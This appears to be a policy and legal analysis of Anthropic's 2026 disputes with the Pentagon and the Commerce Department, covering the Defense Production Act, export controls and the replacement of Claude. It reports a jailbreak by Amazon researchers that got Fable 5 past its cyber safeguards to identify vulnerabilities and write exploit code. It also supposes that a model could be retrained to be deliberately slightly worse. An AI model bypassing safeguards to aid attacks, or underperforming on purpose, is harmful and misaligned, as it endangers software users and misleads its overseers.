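The government filed its opposition on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and he chose them because they were reversed. If the court agrees to take the case, it will ordinarily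 set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders. The Pentagon could still keep excluding Claude meanwhile, unless the judges also suspended the designation, which they declined to do in April.

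## Compelling supply and controlling release

Before excluding Anthropic, Hegseth warned at the meeting on 24 February that the Pentagon might declare the company essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its restrictions. In June the Commerce Department used a different law to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's new models. The government was claiming the power both to make a company supply it and to decide whom else the company could supply.

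### How a rated order works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has renewed it many times. When Hegseth made his threat, the Act ran through September 2026, so any order after that date depends on Congress renewing it again.

The government mostly uses the Act to place rated orders, which are ordinary purchase contracts with a priority rating. Suppose the Pentagon needs extra computing capacity for Claude in a crisis, but other customers are using every processor Anthropic rents. A contracting officer sends Anthropic an order with a rating, a delivery date and a signed statement that the priority rules apply. Anthropic generally has 15 working days to accept or reject it, or 10 if the order has the highest rating. It must accept unless the rules let it refuse, and it can't charge the Pentagon more than it charges others. It then makes other customers wait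 as long as necessary to deliver on time, and passes the rating on to its own suppliers, such as the cloud company. The Act protects Anthropic from damages if the delayed customers sue, and makes it a crime to wilfully disobey the order.

The government routinely buys software this way, according to University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. But priority over other customers would have done little for the Pentagon in February, because it already had Claude Gov on its systems and was complaining about the terms.

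It would have needed two broader powers in the same section of the Act for that. The president can "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of performing it. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. Presidents have rarely used it since, so courts have had little chance to rule on its limits.

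The phrase "national defense" is unlikely to limit the Act's use much. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have kept stretching the phrase to subsidise industries they favour. President Biden had also applied the Act to AI, but he used only its information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

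### Ordering something the company does not sell

Suppose the Pentagon orders a version of Claude small enough to run inside a drone, and Anthropic doesn't make one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the Defense Production Act can force a company to accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily make. The word "capable" in the Act supports this reading, since a company may be capable of making many products it has chosen not to sell.

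James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had intended this. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him, because they let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Commerce can do so only if the Act itself allows the demand, because a regulation can't expand the powers a statute grants. Courts have also become reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutory wording. Baker seems to have the better argument about a product that doesn't exist. It is much less clear whether a familiar product on new terms counts as a different product.

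### Striking out the usage policy

The government's case is that Claude has the same weights and gives the same answers with or without the two bans, so the Pentagon would be ordering an existing product and changing only the terms. The allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions.

Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. It could also cite another Commerce regulation. Unless Commerce directs otherwise, that regulation lets a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic had already dropped most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon, so its terms as a whole were negotiable. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the defence policy had contained the two bans "at all times", which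 is good evidence that those two were regularly established.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher who has studied how the Act applies to AI, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government. He is probably right, though a court might hesitate to approve such a large exercise of a power that has hardly been used for seventy years.

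If the government had won on this point, it would have needed little else from the Act for the model it already had, because only the contract prevented the Pentagon from using the model in the forbidden ways, apart from any refusals by Claude itself.

### Forcing a company to retrain

To remove those refusals, the government would have to order Anthropic to retrain the model. Some people thought Hegseth had threatened this. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, wrote that the government had tried to make Anthropic "redesign the safety architecture of its product". Their description goes further than the undisputed account of the meeting, in which Hegseth spoke of supplying services without the restrictions. Still, the Pentagon might eventually have wanted retraining if Claude had kept refusing its requests.

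A retrained model looks much more like a new product than a relabelled contract does. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining. But that reading would let the government order almost any technology company to build almost anything, and a court would want clearer words from Congress before accepting it.

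The president could not easily fall back on his powers as commander in chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its will. An order that the Defense Production Act clearly covers would therefore have the strongest support, but an order to retrain Claude would lose that support if a court read the Act narrowly. Truman's lawyers had a similar problem, because the Act then contained a procedure for taking property and they admitted that the government had not met the procedure's conditions.

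Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to retrain Claude would be compelled speech. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that public schools could not force pupils to salute the flag, and in 2023 that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that contradicted her beliefs. If training a model is like editing a magazine, an order to train Claude not to refuse surveillance work would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated some algorithmic selection of posts as protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extended. The government could cite a 2006 case in which the Court let Congress withhold money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters, because admitting the recruiters was conduct rather than speech.

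The speech argument seems strongest against an order to rewrite the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. It is much weaker against an order to make the model better at labelling missile launchers, since few people would take a label on a drone image as the company's opinion. It is weakest against an order to remove the usage policy, because Claude's answers would stay the same.

Even a lawful order might not produce the model the Pentagon wanted. An inspector would struggle to tell whether engineers who opposed the order had done their best work, which is harder to check than the weight of a steel delivery. Anthropic could deliver a model that was slightly worse at everything and truthfully say that removing trained behavior often has side effects.

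### Apple's refusal in 2016

The nearest precedent is the dispute between Apple and the FBI over a locked iPhone. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection so that the FBI could try every combination. Apple refused. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that the order was unlawful and that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech. It also feared that the software would weaken other phones. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

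In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, a judge rejected a similar request. He wrote that the government wanted him to give it powers "that Congress chose not to confer".

Both requests relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. That law doesn't address making companies produce things, but the Defense Production Act does, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic than it had against Apple. However, the FBI wanted a small change to one phone, while retraining a frontier model is a large and uncertain project. The FBI ended up finding somebody else to do the job, and the Pentagon did the same when it signed with OpenAI.

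### Essential and dangerous in the same week

By 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen to exclude Anthropic instead, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. In her August ruling, Judge Lin pointed out that an order under the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because a government can need a supplier it distrusts, as several European countries needed Russian gas. But the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would tamper with a future model, and forcing a resentful company to keep supplying models would make tampering more likely. Hegseth therefore can't have been very worried about tampering on 24 February. Lin's point is good evidence about Hegseth's motives, even if it doesn't prove that Claude was safe to use.

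Hegseth may never have meant to issue an order. Baker has observed that officials can often get what they want by having a power available, and Rozenshtein thought the legal uncertainty might be the aim. If so, the threat failed, because Amodei publicly refused two days later. If Hegseth had issued the order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest to avoid criminal penalties, and within days asked a court to suspend it.

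### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans. It got the controls lifted on 30 June and restored access the next day.

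A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had led to the order. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Both sides roughly agree on those facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that a general standard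 of recalling products over such findings would halt nearly all new frontier models.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration. This is the most useful evidence in the dispute because other laboratories could repeat the test. If they got the same results, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government's assessment is not public. A government might also reasonably worry that researchers who found one gap in a few days would soon find a wider one.

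To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the June change made Claude more restrictive for every customer, although the government had wanted fewer limits on it in February.

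Anthropic had also required Fable 5 customers to let it store their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. That may be sensible for a model this capable, but it rules out the arrangement that best suits an agency with secrets, in which the developer never stores the data.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export controls are rules about what Americans may send abroad. The Commerce Department can add to them quickly with an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security noted that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip makers about sales to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply these laws to the mere use of a model.

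Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a copy of Fable 5's weights would easily fit this rule. But a Canadian nurse in Ohio who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet receives only the corrected spreadsheet, while the weights stay on the servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the letter had a weak legal basis. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but covered every foreigner, including the Canadian nurse.

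Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The argument has some merit for a user who sends millions of prompts, but much less for the nurse. The existing rules also exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

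Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, which he wrote before the letter became public. He suggested that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. This would support blocking those answers, but to support a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them, which the two sides disputed. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't already cover it.

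A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling. Another developer that gets such a letter will have to decide within hours whether to obey it, and winning in court later won't bring back the customers it lost.

### Who gets the most capable models

Mythos 5 came back in stages. On 26 June the US government approved its return to a set of US organisations, which Anthropic did not name. Anthropic then said it was coordinating with the government to readmit its other partners, American and foreign. Glasswing includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Before 12 June, Anthropic had decided which partners it trusted with the model. Two weeks later, a company that Anthropic trusted might still have to wait for US government approval, a possibility that also worries allied governments.

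Selective release makes sense for a model that finds software flaws, because it gives the companies that maintain widely used software time to make repairs before attackers have the same tool. The drawback is that someone has to choose who gets early access, and a hospital or a small country's bank has less chance of being chosen than Microsoft, though it may need the repairs as badly.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same control. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that disagreed with the government.

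Anthropic doesn't object to governments having some power of this kind. Days before the June order, Amodei argued that a government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism. The order had no published standard, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. This doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite, but a published test for dangerous models would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

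Anthropic has since proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, with help from other Glasswing partners. It would score each technique on how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on new capability. Developers who write their own tests will tend to write ones they can pass, and the government hasn't agreed to use these scores.

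Testing before release can also give officials influence over timing. On 2 June President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with staff to assist the testers. These arrangements don't give the agencies a veto, but if they find a problem the week before a launch and ask for a delay, the developer now knows that refusing may lead to a letter from Commerce.

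### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The White House announced target dates for the accord's commitments after a later meeting with the companies, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

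| Commitment | What it involves | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and preventing them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | A process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team | Checking that the controls work, and fixing problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Assessing the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
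| A board committee | Reviewing the audits and making the company act on them | First review by 31 January 2027, which the companies "will aim" to meet |

The companies signed voluntarily, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means a company could miss every date in the table without breaking the law. Each company also hires its own auditor, who has some reason to be lenient if they want to keep the client.

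None of the four commitments limits what the government may do with a model or specifies who may have one. The accord would give a company no defence against another Commerce letter like the one in June, or against an order under the Defense Production Act.

The accord may still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a model without proper controls broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital's lawyers could point out that six of the developer's competitors had promised such controls. A signatory that falsely told customers it had met the commitments would also risk a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating several AI companies.

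## Switching suppliers

A government that cannot persuade or force a developer to cooperate can usually buy from another company. The effect of a refusal on what the government does therefore depends on how many other companies have a comparable model, how long a replacement takes, and whether the government already has a model that nobody can withdraw. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the fullest test so far, though most of the evidence comes from the Pentagon.

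### What makes a supplier hard to replace

The Pentagon had few alternatives for classified work when it broke with Anthropic on 27 February 2026. xAI had become the second company cleared for classified systems only that week, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and Google also had Pentagon contracts, but a company must get its model onto a classified network before the Pentagon can use it for this work.

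Counting suppliers can mislead, because suppliers don't decide independently whether to refuse a job. If four developers each had an even chance of refusing and did decide independently, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. But they hire from the same small group of researchers, who often share the same worries. On the day of the break, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he shared Anthropic's red lines, so the Pentagon might have faced two refusals. A second refusal is less likely if the government punishes the first company to refuse, or if other companies can take over its contracts.

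Replacing a model also takes work. After the contract and the security approval, engineers have to install the new model, rewrite the standing instructions written for the old one, and connect the new model to the databases the old one searched. Testers have to repeat their comparisons with human answers. Staff then have to learn where the new model makes mistakes. An analyst who has learned to double-check one model's dates may need to double-check another model's place names. An agency can shorten this work by keeping a second model tested and ready, but it pays for that model every month whether or not the model is needed.

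Open-weight models give an agency the most secure way to leave a supplier, since the developer can't take back a file the agency already has. Meta's terms for Llama, its family of open models, banned military use. Researchers linked to the Chinese army still built a military intelligence tool on an early version, as their published papers showed in 2024. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it. That November it changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

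However, the best open models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, and several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. The Pentagon would hesitate to put a Chinese model on a secret network, even one with no outside connection, because testing can miss hidden flaws. A model somewhat behind the best may be good enough for translating documents or summarising reports, but it is much less useful for finding flaws in an enemy's software, so a developer with the best model for that work keeps some leverage.

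### Seven months to remove Claude

The deadline for removing Claude moved twice. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on 27 August. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then signed a memo dated 6 March that gave commanders 180 days (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*), which moved the deadline to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", possibly because Judge Lin had blocked one of the two designations a week earlier.

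Davies also allowed exemptions beyond the deadline for critical national-security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The Pentagon evidently thought some units might not be able to replace Claude in time.

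The United States went to war with Iran within about a day of the break, and the military was using Claude in its operations there. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon was fighting a war with help from a supplier it had just called an unacceptable threat. Its fears may still have been sincere, since replacing a working system in the middle of a war is also dangerous. But Anthropic's refusal took little away from the military in the short run, because Anthropic couldn't shut Claude Gov down.

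By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military combine intelligence and choose targets, had moved "months ago". The Pentagon had replaced a reluctant supplier before, when Google let its contract for the original Project Maven expire in 2019 and Palantir took over much of the work.

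Soon after the D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September, a spokesperson said the Department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Michael was less definite on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," he replied, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Freedom Bunker's reposted account of the interview. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have been allowing for the use of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. In May he had described Mythos as a separate national-security matter that the whole government was handling.

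If the spokesperson was right, the removal took about seven months. The progress figures come mainly from Michael, who led the break with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the replacement as quick and easy.

### What the Pentagon got instead

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. This is weak evidence about the companies' models, because the users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with a version of Claude that the Pentagon had stopped updating. An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent had the opposite experience, and said they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This isn't a fair comparison of the models either, because the official blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform,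 where staff couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email.

Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading developer changes so often. He is right. If the Pentagon has three tested models on its classified networks, it can also respond to the next refusal by moving the work to another model in days or weeks. Developers will then have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February, unless several refuse together.

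Neither side seems to have named a mission that the Pentagon gave up because of Anthropic's two bans. Anthropic's refusal did set the Pentagon back months of engineering work during a war. It may also have helped OpenAI get some limits written into its contract, since the Pentagon was in a poor position to lose a second supplier that week.

### What happened to Anthropic's business

Some of Anthropic's customers left immediately. The investment firm J2 Ventures said ten of its companies with Pentagon work had stopped using Claude for defence and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, notes that no court has awarded Anthropic damages for the billions of dollars in business it says it lost.

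Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion within a few months, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, a summary of the company's announcements. Its sale of shares to the public in November raised a record $81.3 billion, Asianet Newsable reported in *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. These figures show that Anthropic could afford the claimed losses, but they don't disprove them, because the company might have grown even faster without the dispute.

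Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.7% of its February revenue rate. All its government contracts provided less than 1% of revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a report on its share-sale prospectus. A start-up that depends on defence contracts could hardly have made the same choice.

The US government can do far more damage to a developer through the developer's other customers. The prospectus warned investors that the government could repeat the June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. But officials don't always agree about whom to punish. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*,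 2026).

Anthropic itself rents a large amount of computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of one of the models that replaced Claude. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world". He said Anthropic could leave with three to six months' notice, depending on the contract.

### Israel's cloud suppliers

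On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In August the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing an enormous archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

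Smith said the investigators had not looked at the ministry's data. They examined Microsoft's own emails, accounts and other business records, which supported parts of the journalists' story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A cloud company can therefore learn something about a breach without reading a customer's data. But Microsoft needed the journalists' reporting to know what to look for. A review it published that May had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

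The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the army had lost no operational capability. This is believable, even though officials tend to say it, because the unit had seven weeks between the story and the cut-off, and recordings are easier to move than a system built around one company's model. There is little sign that Microsoft's withdrawal ended the surveillance.

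Israel had already tried to prevent such a refusal in Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli state. In October 2025 the same three outlets, citing leaked finance ministry documents, reported that the contract forbids the companies to suspend or restrict Israel's use, even if that use breaks their standard terms, and sets penalties if they do. If a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to disclose the order, the company must reportedly alert Israel in secret by sending a payment that matches the country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is +1.

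Google and Amazon denied evading any legal duty. Google has also said that Israeli ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Such an agreement might not limit the ministries much if the contract overrides those documents where they conflict.

The clause is meant to stop either company from cutting Israel off, even if it discovers a forbidden use. It also affects who gets the work, whether or not anyone discovers such a use. Microsoft bid for Nimbus and lost, and the Guardian's sources said its refusal of some Israeli demands had hurt the bid. The clause seems never to have been tested, since neither company is known to have tried to cut Israel off. If one did, the clause would give Israel a claim for money, but it wouldn't excuse an American company from obeying an American order.

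### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had no other supplier to turn to when SpaceX refused it. Its army depended on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX says in its terms that Starlink isn't designed or intended for use with weapons. In September 2022 Ukraine used Starlink to steer sea drones full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection near the coast.

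Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea during the attack. After Musk objected, Isaacson corrected this to say that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. On this account, SpaceX didn't have to discover the attack on its own, because Ukraine had to ask for coverage.

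In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company had limited Ukraine's ability to control drones with Starlink. SpaceX can do this because its network needs each terminal's approximate location to provide service.

Ukraine kept using Starlink and looked for other ways to guide its drones. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had contracted with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, so a government with some leverage over the company had a formal agreement covering that service. Germany later paid for a rival service from Eutelsat, a French company. In April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink.

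SpaceX's refusal had a much larger immediate effect than Anthropic's or Microsoft's. SpaceX controlled the service when Ukraine needed it, and Ukraine couldn't find a substitute during an attack that would be over in hours. Unit 8200 had weeks to move its archive, and the Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude.

These are only a few cases, and the public knows about them because of lawsuits, leaks and a biography. A developer that privately turns down an agency rarely announces it, and an agency that then drops its plan has no reason to either. Anthropic's refusals of law-enforcement contractors in 2025 became public because officials complained to reporters. Nobody has shown whether those contractors found another model or gave up. The known cases can't establish how often refusals work, because unreported refusals could be preventing a great deal or almost nothing.

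### Governments that depend on American companies

A government outside the United States can lose access to a model because the developer refuses to supply it or because the US government orders the developer to stop. Allied governments had no part in the June decision to block foreigners from Fable 5. What a foreign government could lose depends mostly on where it runs the model.

| How the government gets the model | What the developer could cut off | What Washington could cut off |
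|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The model, immediately | The model, by an order to the developer |
| An American cloud company's data centre in the government's country | The model, if the cloud company cooperates | The model, by an order to either company |
| Closed weights on the government's isolated machines | New versions and support | New versions, support and future supplies of American chips |
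| Open weights on the government's own machines | Later releases | Future supplies of American chips |

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court still decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

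American companies have offered contracts to calm such fears. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would put this in their contracts. A lawsuit might delay an order, but Microsoft would have to obey if it lost. The promise also doesn't stop American authorities from obtaining data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee they would never obtain French data without France's agreement.

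Isolated machines give better protection. In September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence agreed to pay Google £400 million for a cloud system that can run without a connection to Google. Britain could keep running such a system for some time after a dispute with the United States, though without new versions its models would slowly fall behind.

France has gone further and bought from a French developer, Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. An order from the US government to an American developer would not apply to those models. If Mistral refused a military use, the dispute would fall under French law, and French voters could at least replace the ministers involved. But Mistral trains and runs its models on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and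 its models have generally ranked behind the best American ones.

That gap matters more for some tasks than others. France can probably summarise intelligence reports well enough with a Mistral model. But if it wants the strongest model for finding flaws in the software that runs its hospitals and power stations, it may still have to ask an American company, which may have to ask the US government for permission.

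## Who should set the limits

Being able to withhold a model, or to override its maker's terms, doesn't give anyone the right to do so. People who argue about who should decide mostly give one of three answers: the elected officials who run the government, the company that made the model, or the legislature.

In the Anthropic dispute, Dario Amodei and Joel Thayer both accept that the Pentagon can buy elsewhere and that Anthropic can refuse to sell. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that it was the Pentagon's "prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision", as Fortune (2026) reported. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in court, wrote in August that a company may "decline its business". They disagree about conditional sales, in which the company supplies a model for some lawful uses but not others.

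### The case for elected officials

Wartime decisions risk some people's lives to protect others, and in a democracy voters should be able to remove whoever makes them. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary and cut his budget, but the public has no way to dismiss Amodei. Thayer argued that a company can't expect to become "embedded in military systems" while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

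This argument depends heavily on the word "embedded". A condition looks harmless when both parties sign, because the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Two years later, officers have built their routines around the model and need months to replace it, so the same condition might stop an operation. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that opening up Claude for all lawful purposes would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". But he and other officials did not explain how they wanted to use Claude, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

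Hegseth went further than Thayer. Change Research's poll report, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), summarised his view as being that AI companies have a duty to support national defence "without conditions". If that is his view, even a polite refusal to sell would be wrong. This is much harder to defend than Thayer's view, since the government doesn't ordinarily make companies bid for its work, even weapons makers.

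The main problem with relying on elected officials is that the people who want to use the model also decide what "lawful" means, often in secret. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology told the D.C. Circuit that enforcement of existing privacy law is also weak. Their brief cites a 2013 Reuters report that the US government had directed agents to cover up a programme used to investigate Americans. If a defendant never learns how agents found the evidence against him, his lawyer can't ask a judge whether they found it lawfully. Voters also can't punish a decision they never hear about, so secrecy damages the accountability that is supposed to justify giving officials the final say.

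A defender of the executive can reply that better inspectors would solve the problem of secrecy. An agency's inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress can read classified files, whereas Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. Elections also change who inspects. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, promised oversight that includes "examining contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

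This reply is good when a committee knows what to ask for, but weaker when an agency lawyer has written an opinion that nobody outside the agency has heard of.

### The case for the developer

A developer can state the limits of its product without claiming a veto over the customer's work, as a ladder maker does when it prints a maximum load on its ladders. Amodei made a similar argument for Anthropic in his statement of 26 February, writing that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A developer sees its model fail in testing before any customer does. Anthropic also risked its Pentagon contract by giving this warning, which makes the warning more believable than an advertisement.

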